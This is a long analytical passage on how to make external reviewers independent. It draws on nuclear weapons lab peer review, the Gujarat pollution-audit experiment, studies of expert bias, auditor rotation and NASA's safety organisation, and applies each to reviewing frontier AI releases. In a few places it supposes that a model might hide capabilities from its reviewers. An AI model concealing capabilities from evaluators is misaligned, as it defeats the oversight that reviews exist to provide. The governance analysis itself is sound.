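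The National Academies found no flaw that reviewers had missed, but this is weak evidence that reviewers are missing nothing, because there have been no nuclear tests since 1992 to expose a flaw that every reviewer missed. According to the figures in Livermore's reply, a third of the designs had problems and tests revealed three-quarters of those, so nuclear tests revealed problems in about a quarter of all designs after the weapons had entered service. The laboratories had thought each of these weapons reliable. Their reviews were less thorough then, so the rate may not apply today.

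### The W76, reviewed twice and still disputed

The W76, a Los Alamos warhead carried on submarine missiles, went through an unusually thorough review after nuclear testing ended. The National Academies date the review to 1996 and 1997. Two teams separately examined the warhead's design, test history and inspection records to find the parts that needed changing in a coming refurbishment. One team came from Los Alamos and Sandia's New Mexico site, and the other from Livermore and Sandia's California site. The review helped the government set up its procedure for refurbishing other warheads.

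The government then replaced the method with smaller, less formal reviews that seemed less cumbersome. Agnew and colleagues put the W76 review at about three and a half years and calculated that, at this pace, the laboratories would need more than 30 years to review the whole stockpile. The work also took up the most experienced designers' time. The panel still wanted to keep the double review in a faster form. It thought the proposed substitute, which centred on recalibrating computer models, was too limited and lacked "true peer review". The independent assessment teams did not bring back a regular second set of calculations until 2008.

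Livermore did examine one other Los Alamos design in depth in those years, the W80 cruise missile warhead. In 2001 the government assigned Livermore to refurbish it, and responsibility for the nuclear package moved there as well. Livermore's team had to understand the whole design before changing it, and Los Alamos then reviewed the team's work several times. A laboratory about to take responsibility for a weapon has a strong reason to look for hidden faults, which an outside reviewer may not have.

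Even the double review of the W76 left one serious objection unresolved. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The W76 Warhead*, which draws on a New York Times article of April 3, 2005, traces it to Richard Morse, a physicist who had left Los Alamos in 1976 and returned in 1996 for the review. His simulations suggested that tiny manufacturing irregularities could make the warhead's very thin radiation case break up too early, causing the weapon to fail. Nobody pursued the issue at the time. Morse raised it again in 2003, while the laboratory was working on the refurbishment, and Los Alamos held a heated secret meeting about it in March 2004.

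By 2005 four critics, three of them former Los Alamos scientists and one who still worked there, were arguing that the W76 was highly unreliable. Everet Beckner, who oversaw the arsenal at the NNSA, told the newspaper that it was the warhead officials worried about most. It was also one of the oldest warheads, and officials were already planning to refurbish it because of its age, so his remark doesn't show that he agreed with the critics. Nuclear Weapon Archive's account, last updated in January 2007, includes no reply from Los Alamos and reports no known work on the problem after the meeting.

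The critics got a hearing, but outsiders never saw an answer to their objection. Los Alamos may have answered it fully in classified calculations, and the critics may have been wrong. Three of the four had already left the laboratory, so they had less to lose by speaking. By then a red team could have raised the objection in time for the director's annual letter, but the letters are classified, so the public cannot tell whether any team did.

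### A contest that left mistrust

Competition makes reviewers try harder, but it may also do lasting damage to trust. In the mid-2000s the two laboratories competed to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new weapon that the government hoped to approve without nuclear tests. Each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting, in front of officials from the NNSA and the Defense Department. According to the National Academies, the critics found substantive improvements to both designs. But the laboratories resented having to do this so early and in front of that audience, and they still mistrusted the NNSA in 2015.

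The NNSA chose Livermore's design in March 2007. Hafemeister describes it as the more cautious of the two because it had already undergone nuclear testing. The laboratories had criticised each other's designs for months, but the case for the new warhead was still not convincing. Lobsenz reported in Defense Daily that JASON, which had no design in the contest, concluded that the Energy Department needed more experiments and more independent review of them. Congress cancelled the programme before either laboratory had built a prototype.

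The National Academies recommended that in future contests the laboratories first criticise each other's work at the technical level, with time to respond before anyone presents the results outside the NNSA. This would probably make the exchanges more candid. But the customers would then hear mainly about the objections the designers could not resolve or talk the critics out of.

### Why shared methods matter

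A second reviewer is useful only for the flaws that the first one misses. Suppose that each reviewer misses a given flaw with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability *p*². If their errors have correlation *r*, the probability is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

The extra term is there because *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a yes-or-no event, and the correlation *r* determines how much of that variance the two reviewers share. With *p* = 0.2, both reviewers miss 4% of flaws if *r* is 0, and 12% if *r* is 0.5. If *r* is 1, they miss 20%, the same as one reviewer alone.

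A second reviewer as skilled as the first catches 80% of the flaws the first one missed if their errors are independent, but only 40% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A much weaker reviewer, who misses half of all flaws but whose errors are unrelated to the first reviewer's, would do better than the correlated one, catching half of what the first missed and bringing the joint miss rate down to 10%. This may be why people with no weapons experience made two of the most useful contributions in the National Academies' study. The percentages are only illustrative, because nobody has published *p* or *r* for the weapons laboratories.

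Several things make the laboratories more likely to make the same mistakes. The National Academies reported that many staff and managers move between them, and that the NNSA and others encourage the two design laboratories to cooperate, including by sharing computer codes and ways of analysing results. Some observers feared that this would erode their independence. The committee advised the directors to watch who sits on review panels, and it recommended that both laboratories keep separate design capabilities with different methods. Keeping separate capabilities matters more than watching panel membership, because two panels with no members in common can still make the same mistake if they run the same code.

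Since 2001 the laboratories have also been developing a common framework for comparing margins with uncertainties, according to GAO. This makes their results much easier to compare, but if the framework leaves out a way a weapon can fail, both laboratories may overlook it. Reviews above the laboratory level are also less separate than they look. In 1999 Agnew and colleagues noted that the Energy Secretary, the Nuclear Weapons Council and Strategic Command all relied on the same detailed technical work.

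Engineers call this problem common-mode failure when one cause disables several hardware systems at once. The NNSA asked JASON (2016) to study the risk because the agency planned to have fewer warhead designs and to use the same non-nuclear components in several of them. Assessors who share codes and training create a similar risk, which is harder to see than the risk from a shared component.

The two laboratories also had owners in common. Congress ordered a new competition for the contracts in 2004, and both winning companies had Bechtel and the University of California among their parent organisations, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Nuclear Security Administration Management of Its National Security Laboratories* (2012). In 2016 Representative Jim Cooper asked whether identical boards might weaken the laboratories' reviews of each other. The study's co-chairs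 replied, in the record of the House Armed Services Committee, that the laboratories would avoid the problem as long as each director stayed vigilant. That safeguard depends on two people who answer to those boards. But common ownership is probably a smaller danger than common methods, since the laboratories competed fiercely during the decades before 2004 when the University of California managed both.

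The laboratories still differ. Peercy told the same House hearing that their models gave different answers, which raises the question of which one is right. The laboratories have settled some of these differences, including a long-standing one over how plutonium behaves under pressure. The National Academies count that as a success, because both laboratories now understand plutonium better and their simulations are less uncertain. But it also makes the laboratories more alike, so if the agreed account is wrong in some respect, both are less able to notice than before.

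### What outsiders cannot check

The public evidence comes mostly from people inside the weapons programme or close to it, and nearly all the outcomes are classified. This secrecy is partly the result of an attempt to make the critics more candid. In the 1990s the assessment documents were classified at a level that was adequate for good news but too low for a finding that a weapon needed a nuclear test. Agnew and colleagues worried that this could discourage people from reporting problems and recommended classifying all the letters, as the law now requires. The change removed a reason to hold back bad news, but outsiders can no longer see whether the letters contain any.

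The same panel found no reason to question the assessments up to that point, but it warned that the process could turn into a "looking-good" exercise in which people avoid hard questions and play down risks. It wanted the directors to give staff the resources and incentives to look for faults, and insisted that a correct assessment was a success even when the news was bad. Congress later added the red teams, but they report to the director under review, who also chooses the independent assessment team's questions. Outsiders cannot tell whether any director has used that position to avoid a subject.

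Rivalry is also a poor check on mistakes that would benefit both laboratories. Both depend on the nuclear weapons budget and gain when Congress believes that the stockpile needs more experiments, facilities or designers. Livermore might expose a bad Los Alamos warhead, but it has much less reason to expose an exaggerated case for spending on both laboratories. The contractors' fees add to the concern. In 2012 an independent committee told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the laboratory directors considered fees important but still aimed mainly to manage the laboratories in the public interest. The independent committee nevertheless called for "constant vigilance". The best evidence for the directors' position is the findings on pit lifetimes, which the laboratories reported even though they weakened the case for new work.

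There is also no good comparison. The United States has had two design laboratories since 1952, so nobody knows how many more errors a single one would have made. Sandia is the closest comparison, and its in-house reviewers missed the error that the British reviewer found. But Sandia also relies more on testing, so one missed error is weak evidence of what a second laboratory would add.

Culture may also explain some of the candour. In ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 12*, John Harvey, a former defence official, described the weapons programme's traditional culture as one that put scientific excellence above everything else, accepted that laboratories would disagree with federal officials, and encouraged intense competition between ideas. Those habits go back to the Manhattan Project, about 60 years before Congress required red teams, and no study has separated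 their effect from that of the rules.

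## Experiments on paid auditors, hired experts and dissent in groups

Researchers have run experiments on some of the pressures that the weapons programme's rules address. The participants were factory auditors, forensic psychologists and students, not AI reviewers, but the experiments compared similar people under different arrangements, which nobody can do with the programme's historical record.

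### What an objection costs a reviewer

Take a reviewer who has found a problem and has to decide whether to report it. Call the benefit of objecting *B*. It might include a reputation for honesty or simply a clear conscience. Let *p* be the amount by which an objection raises the chance of losing future work from the client, and *V* the value of that work. A reviewer who weighs only these things will object if

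*B* > *p* × *V*.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a small firm earns $200,000 a year from reviewing one AI developer's models and hopes to continue for five years, so *V* is $1 million. If an objection raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, objecting costs the firm $300,000 on average. If the firm values the benefit of objecting at $100,000, it keeps quiet, even when its staff are sure they are right.

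Suppose an outside body draws each year's reviewer by lot from a pool of qualified firms and pays a fixed fee. The developer can no longer drop a critic or rehire a friendly reviewer, so *p* falls to zero and the firm objects. But this works only if the lottery covers everything of value that the developer can offer. If the firm also hopes to sell the developer $1 million of other services, and an objection lowers the chance of that sale by 15 percentage points, objecting has an expected cost of $150,000 and the firm again stays silent. The developer could also withdraw something other than money, such as the access to its models that a research organisation like METR needs.

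Checking the reviewer's work makes silence costly too. If someone repeats the review with probability *q*, and a reviewer who hid a problem then loses *L*, the reviewer will object if

*B* + *q* × *L* > *p* × *V*.

With a 20% chance of a repeat and a loss of $500,000, hiding the problem costs $100,000 on average. This raises the left side in the original example to $200,000, still less than $300,000. The check alone is not enough because the client still prefers a lenient reviewer and does the hiring.

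### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to hire and pay a private auditor every year. The auditor measured pollution in three seasons and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

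In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study. Some auditors probably skipped some measurements. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

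Together with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, 45,000 rupees in the first year, instead of a negotiated fee from the plant.
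- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of the plants still under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot from boiler chimneys, but the re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had put 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously good, but only 19% of the re-checks fell there. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings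 falsely showed compliance.

The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. But auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Auditors had been limited to three years at the same plant all along, so rotation had not been enough to keep reports honest while plants chose each new auditor.

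Plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% cut in emissions. The reduction was mainly in water pollution. The size of the overall estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.

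Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to punish extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where readings were more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% where they were up to one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed what plants did only where someone was prepared to act on them. An AI reviewer's objections would probably have even less effect if they reached nobody with power over the release.

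### Which parts of the package mattered

The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, at a higher fee than plants normally paid. They had too few plants to test each part separately. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checks would be a weak deterrent if plants still rewarded lenient auditors by rehiring them.

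Accuracy pay started a year later, which gives a clue about its effect. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. But all those plants got it at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

Re-checking reviewers' work and paying them for accuracy would be the hardest parts to copy at an AI developer. A pollution reading has a right answer, and a second laboratory can check it ten days later. Another team could likewise repeat a reviewer's test of whether a model can write a working cyberattack. But that team could not settle so quickly whether a model is "unlikely" to have covert capabilities, so a body that paid reviewers for accuracy would have nothing to measure that judgment against. If it instead paid them for agreeing with a second reviewer, a reviewer who noticed something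 new would lose pay.

Gujarat also had plenty of auditors, with 42 firms working in the first year, but few organisations can review a frontier model. A reviewer also needs time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better where learning the client's business is costly. They followed the reform for only two years, and they warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with auditors.

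Gujarat adopted the reforms in 2015, and according to J-PAL the state's software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the match. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that also require random assignment, but another clause makes this requirement unclear by allowing auditors to take on work that a company gives them. The rules leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines, and Mongabay's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that they do not address the conflict of interest that payment can create.

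### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

A more recent laboratory experiment suggests that India may have fixed the more important half. In *Online Appendix to Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés describe a game about social audits, which companies use to check how responsibly their suppliers behave. Participants, whose average age was about 20, played firms or auditors. Each auditor saw incomplete evidence about whether a firm was good or bad and then had to report it as one or the other. The fee was always 60 tokens. In one version the firm chose and paid the auditor, in another it paid an auditor it had not chosen, and in the third it neither chose nor paid the auditor.

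Auditors gave a favourable report 74% of the time when the firm had chosen and paid them, 60% when it had only paid them, and 64% when it had done neither. In a second study the figures were 69%, 64% and 62%, and chance could explain the overall differences. But when the evidence there suggested that a firm was probably bad, auditors it had chosen gave it a favourable report 42% of the time, about twice the rate of the other auditors.

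Firms that could choose their auditors picked lenient ones. They could see each auditor's past reports, and 85% said they preferred auditors who had often reported favourably. The first firm chose an auditor in 65% of rounds if that auditor had reported favourably more than 80% of the time, and in only 34% to 42% of rounds otherwise.

In the main paper, *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés conclude that payment alone did not make auditors more lenient, and that taking away a supplier's choice of auditor might be enough to prevent leniency. If that holds for AI, a developer could pay for its reviews as long as someone else chose the reviewer. This would be much easier to arrange than paying reviewers from a central fund. But the participants played a short game for small sums, and the fee was fixed, whereas a real client can haggle over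 the budget or pay late. The second study also found a smaller effect than the first.

Studies of real reforms apply only partly to independent reviewers of AI releases. In 2011 Italy stopped letting mayors appoint the auditors of their own towns' budgets and began drawing them at random. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns' surpluses and debt repayments improved after the change because towns raised more tax. The gains were greatest where auditors had been most at risk of falling under the mayor's influence. Towns switched at different times, so Vannutelli could compare those that had switched with those still waiting, although the reform was not a randomised experiment.

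The Italian gains were also larger where the auditors had more expertise. A lottery removes the client's influence but can assign someone who understands less about the work. For a frontier model, the loss of skill could easily outweigh the gain in independence, so whoever ran the lottery would have to keep weak reviewers out of the pool, even if that left only a few people.

Money seems to have mattered more in China, where a reform centralised control of city audit offices. Chu, Fisman and colleagues found in *Audit Centralization and Audit Quality* (2026) that audits improved even in cities whose auditors had been in post since before 2016. They attribute the improvement to stronger incentives and bigger budgets rather than better selection of auditors. The benefits were strongest in provinces that also centralised the offices' funding. Because these were permanent offices with budgets,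 the result probably applies better to a standing review body than to a firm on a one-off contract.

A review can be useful even when the reviewer has a conflict of interest. India also requires companies with revenue above a certain threshold to have an outside audit for tax purposes. *Watchdogs or Accomplices?* (Choudhary and Gupta, 2025) uses changes in that threshold to estimate that these audits can raise tax payments by about 45% on average. So a reviewer picked and paid by an AI developer may still be much better than no reviewer.

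### Experts who do not notice their own bias

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their numbers were false. An expert can also favour a client without realising it, and then protection against dismissal helps much less.

Opposing experts often disagree in court, but this doesn't prove that being hired changes their opinions, because lawyers may pick experts who already agree with them. To separate the two explanations, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on two widely used risk scales, using the same case files (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013). They misled some into believing that the prosecution had hired them and others into believing that the defence had.

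Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. Murrie and colleagues report differences of up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

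In Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, Murrie recalled that when participants were asked who was most prone to the bias, nearly all named a group they did not belong to. Experts in public jobs named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and people new to the field named its veterans.

Murrie and colleagues compared the two sides with each other, so the result doesn't show which side was closer to the truth. It's also unclear whether the bias would be stronger or weaker among AI reviewers. The forensic experts used well-researched scales, and reviewers of a new technology have fewer fixed standards to limit their bias, which could make it stronger. But the bias could also be weaker, since an expert working for one side in a trial may feel part of a team in a way that someone reviewing a risk report does not.

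Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that accountants, like other professionals, are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. They call this theory moral seduction. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people with a conflict of interest merely say what suits their side or come to believe it. They compared participants' public statements with their private judgements, including some that participants had a clear incentive to make objectively. Affiliation with one side influenced both. Because the public and private answers were consistent, Moore and colleagues concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments.

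The calculation with *B*, *p* and *V* omits this because it starts with a reviewer who has already seen the problem. Reviewers who have sincerely convinced themselves that a worry is unfounded have nothing to report, however secure their jobs are.

In Pensamiento and Valdés's game, by contrast, auditors were no more likely to believe that a firm was good because it had chosen them, but they reported it as good anyway. The effect was clearest among those who said they felt an obligation to the firm. The evidence they saw may explain the difference, because it was close to a set of odds and therefore hard to misread. Judging the safety of a new model leaves much more room for wishful thinking. If reviewers sincerely believe their biased judgments, a developer's critics need to come from an organization with different loyalties, as Livermore's teams do when they assess Los Alamos warheads.

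### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

A cheaper option is for the developer to appoint an internal devil's advocate, who would argue against each release regardless of their own opinion.

In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes the set-up. Each participant discussed a compensation claim in writing with what seemed to be three other people, but the researchers had scripted the others' messages. Two of them shared the participant's view that the payment should be low. The third either agreed or argued for a high payment. Some participants believed that this dissenter meant it, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were the same in both cases, so only their apparent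 sincerity differed.

When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly came up with more support for their initial view and explored alternatives less. In a follow-up, Nemeth's group varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion and measured the number and quality of the solutions they proposed. Sincere dissent did better than every version of the devil's advocate role. Executives who listen to an appointed critic could therefore become more confident in a release without reconsidering it.

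Other research has found benefits from appointing a critic. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that groups in past research did better with either a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry than when they relied on experts without any organised conflict. In dialectical inquiry, a group debates a plan against an alternative built on opposite assumptions.

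These findings are compatible because Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no critic, while Nemeth compared one with a sincere critic. An appointed critic is probably better than none but worse than a sincere one. Nemeth's dissenters could only argue, but an outside reviewer can also bring new test results, and a failed safety test should worry executives whether or not the person presenting it is sincere.

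The red teams at the weapons laboratories differ somewhat from devil's advocates because the law requires them to challenge the assessment without dictating what they conclude. A member who finds nothing wrong can say so, which gives the director reason to take an objection seriously. An AI developer could give its reviewers the same instructions and make sure that at least one of them already doubts the case for release. That reviewer may be biased in the opposite direction from the staff who wrote the risk report, but is less likely to miss the same problems.

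## Rotation, reporting lines and protected dissent in other industries

Even a reviewer who starts out sceptical may come to share the staff's assumptions after working with them for years. Accounting regulators try to prevent this by making auditors step down after a fixed time. But a reviewer's warning must also reach someone who can act on it, and the reviewer must be able to give it without losing their job. NASA, the US nuclear regulator and the US drug regulator have all had to deal with these two problems.

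### How long an auditor may stay

In the United States, the time limit applies to individual partners, and the audit firm can stay indefinitely. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limited the partner who leads a listed company's audit, and the partner who reviews the lead's work, to five years in a row. A February 2003 rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added a five-year break before either partner may return. The profession's own earlier rule had allowed seven years and required only two years away.

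The SEC wanted to balance a "fresh look" against continuity. It first proposed rotating many more partners, and one commenter replied that a single multinational client would then need 181 new partners in 88 countries. Others warned that some countries and specialities had very few people who could take over. The SEC narrowed the rule to focus on partners who both make the final accounting decisions and deal closely with the client's senior managers. The same test would work for AI reviews. The person who signs the review and negotiates with the developer would have a time limit, but a specialist who only runs the biology tests could stay longer.

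The European Union also limits how long the audit firm itself can stay. Under a 2014 regulation, a bank, insurer or listed company may keep the same firm for up to ten years. Member states may extend this to 20 years if the company puts the work out to public tender, or to 24 if it then hires more than one firm to audit it jointly. The firm must then wait four years before auditing the company again. The main audit partners must leave after seven years and may return three years later. Member states can also set shorter limits, and Accountancy Europe (2022) published a guide to their differing choices.

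The regulation is meant to preserve some of what the old auditor knew. The outgoing firm must give its successor access to the reports it gave the company's audit committee, and senior staff rotate in phases so that the whole team doesn't leave at once. An AI developer could require the same kind of handover with very little effort or expense.

European law also protects auditors who disagree with a client. A 2006 directive allows a company to dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, which don't include a difference of opinion about accounting. If an auditor is dismissed or resigns, the audit regulator must receive an explanation. But the first contract can be as short as a year, so a company that dislikes its auditor's opinions may be able to wait for it to end and hire someone else.

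### What happens when the auditor changes

Audit quality is hard to measure because outsiders rarely see what the auditor found and made the client fix. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used unusually direct data from China, where the partners who sign an audit also have to rotate after five years. The data showed when an auditor had made a company correct its draft accounts. These corrections were more frequent in the departing partner's final year and in the new partner's first year.

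The rise in the first year is what a fresh look should produce. The rise in the final year may be more useful, since it suggests partners become more careful when they expect a successor to read their files. A developer could get some of that benefit by telling reviewers from the start that someone else will take over their notes.

In the United States the effect is much harder to find. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) used confidential data from the regulator that inspects audit firms. The data covered 3,333 clients of six large firms between 2008 and 2014, with 3,852 changes of partner, 62% of them because of the five-year limit. The study measured audit quality by corrected accounts, suspicious accounting adjustments, faults that inspectors found in the audits, and several other signs. On average, quality didn't fall the longer a partner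 stayed, and there was little sign that it improved when a new partner arrived.

The one exception was that companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a change of partner. New partners may have been finding their predecessors' mistakes, but with this many measures, one could easily change by chance.

All these partners worked under the five-year limit, so the study can't show what would happen in the eighth or twelfth year with the same client. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be too short for quality to slip much. They also found that audit firms work to prevent problems at the handover. New partners put in more hours in their first year, and at large, complex clients the next partner seems to shadow the old one before taking over. Rotation may do so little visible harm partly because the firms pay for a long handover.

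Changing the whole firm is more disruptive. In the first year after the 431 such changes in the same data, the new firms worked far more hours for lower fees, and inspectors were more likely to find fault with their audits. The new firms were also more likely to report a serious weakness in the client's financial controls. Gipper and colleagues attribute both results to unfamiliarity. But the new firms may also have reported more weaknesses because they noticed problems the previous auditors had missed. Gipper and colleagues acknowledge that companies that change auditors may already have been in trouble.

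Smaller firms may find rotation harder. Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, found that new partners had difficulties in their first year at the four largest audit firms, and for at least three years at other firms. The difficulties also appeared greater in smaller offices and where the auditor didn't specialise in the client's industry. Most organisations that review frontier models are small. If one of them needed three years to learn how a developer works and had to leave after five, it would have only two years to use that knowledge.

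When Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, it asked for a study of requiring companies to change audit firms. GAO concluded in 2003 that this might not be the most efficient way to improve audits, according to *Auditor tenure and rotation* (Lennox, 2014). One reason was the loss of institutional knowledge, according to a passage quoted in vLex's *Audit rotation misinformation*. A 2018 study by Singer and Zhang disagreed, and cast doubt on whether changing the audit partner adequately substitutes for changing the firm (CPA Practice Advisor, 2018).

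Researchers have found that compulsory partner rotation makes audits better, worse or no different, depending on the country and the measure. If rotation had a large effect in either direction, their results would probably agree more.

### Thousands of factory audits

Factory inspections are closer to AI reviews in one respect, because inspectors must look for problems that managers may prefer to hide. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyses 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009, mostly to tell well-known brands whether their suppliers used child labour, blocked fire exits or broke other rules on working conditions.

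Auditors found 6.5 violations on average. When at least one member of the team had audited the factory before, the count was 4% lower, or about 6.2. When the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, the count was 8% lower, or about 5.9.

Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory with one another, so returning auditors' lower counts can't be explained just by good factories keeping the same auditors. They also allowed for factories improving over time. A factory's second audit usually found nearly one violation fewer than its first, and its fourth nearly three fewer than its first. The auditing company said it assigned people according to their languages, their availability and the need for a qualified leader. Those assignments weren't random, but the criteria give no obvious reason for lenient auditors to return to the same factory.

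Experience mattered more than familiarity. If *T* is the number of years that the team's longest-serving member had worked for the auditing company, the expected number of violations was proportional to

exp(0.07*T* − 0.004*T*²).

With *T* = 5, a team would find about 20% more violations than with *T* = 1. The gain from each extra year shrinks as *T* grows, and the predicted number of violations peaks at around nine years, though that figure is rough because the coefficients are rounded. Each extra training course that the best-trained member had completed was associated with another 0.14 violations, so two courses made about as much difference as replacing a returning auditor with a new one. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Compared with teams of men, teams of women found about 6% more violations and mixed teams about 7% more.

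So rotation can easily backfire. Suppose a team's most experienced auditor has five years' service and already knows the factory. Replacing that person with someone in their first year would gain about 4% from a fresh look but lose about 17% from inexperience. Three-year postings at Sandia, the weapons laboratory, avoid some of this loss because new assessors are already technical experts. Because there are so few qualified AI reviewers, a strict time limit could mean replacing someone who knows a developer's models with someone who has to learn them from scratch.

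Unlike in the Gujarat experiment, nobody went back to these factories to check, so Short and colleagues could not count the violations that everyone missed. Newcomers might report more violations partly because they misunderstand what they see. But that probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the experienced and well-trained teams also reported more.

The managers who assign auditors paid little attention to any of this. Few of those Short and colleagues interviewed worried about sending the same auditor back, and several pointed out that it could make the audit quicker and cheaper.

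### Who paid NASA's safety staff

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that the way NASA worked contributed to the accident as much as the foam did.

After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices, but their funding was tied to the programmes they were supposed to check. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office independent of those programmes, with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office at its headquarters but didn't give it that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes for money. GAO criticised this arrangement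 in 1990, but NASA didn't change it.

A review team in 1999 also found that NASA's safety organisation wasn't independent enough, and that managers were using past successes to justify taking more risk. In 2002 another group proposed that every launch should need "three keys". NASA and its main contractor would hold two, and an independent safety office would hold the third, so that the office could stop any launch. NASA had no such office when Columbia took off on its last flight in January 2003.

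Formally independent reviewers did not always give a warning either. Congress created an outside safety panel for NASA after the Apollo fire. In 1996 the panel reviewed the agency's plan to hand much of the shuttle work to a single contractor and found that it had not created unacceptable risks. The Columbia board later concluded that the change had made an already weak safety system weaker and more complicated.

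While the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit, a group of engineers tried to work out how badly foam had damaged it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the engineers had the right expertise and a good leader, but their remit was vague and they had little direct contact with the managers running the mission. The board called this lack of contact the most compelling reason why communication about the foam was so poor. The engineers wanted photographs of the wing, but managers didn't obtain them. According to the board, the engineers in effect had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe.

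AI reviewers could easily end up in the same position. A reviewer who suspects that a model is hiding a capability may need more tests to prove it, and the developer decides whether to allow them. If the release goes ahead unless the reviewer can prove the danger, the developer can secure it by refusing those tests.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority, which would own the engineering requirements and be the only body able to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. The board also wanted the safety organisation to have direct authority over safety staff at every level, according to Spaceflight Now's summary. One board member, Stephen Turcotte, told Warwick of Flight International that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". NASA accepted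 in its follow-up report that its safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence.

NASA opened an engineering and safety centre that could run its own tests, and later gave engineers outside the shuttle programme formal authority over technical standards. According to BTW Media, an outside task group judged that the agency had met the intent of 12 of the board's 15 conditions for flying again. The shuttle Discovery lost another large piece of foam when it flew in July 2005.

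A revealing test of the new arrangements came in June 2006, before the next flight. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both voted against launching because more foam could break off. Michael Griffin, the agency's administrator, overruled them, and the crew flew and came home safely. He had argued that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait on the International Space Station for a rescue, and that a delay would put pressure on later flights. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that the crew could shelter on the station and didn't take the matter further, but they put their objections in writing.

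One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But unlike in 2003, the objection reached the person in charge before the launch, and he had to explain why he disagreed. Under a three-key rule, O'Connor could have stopped the flight. Whether that would have been better depends on how much a few months' delay was worth.

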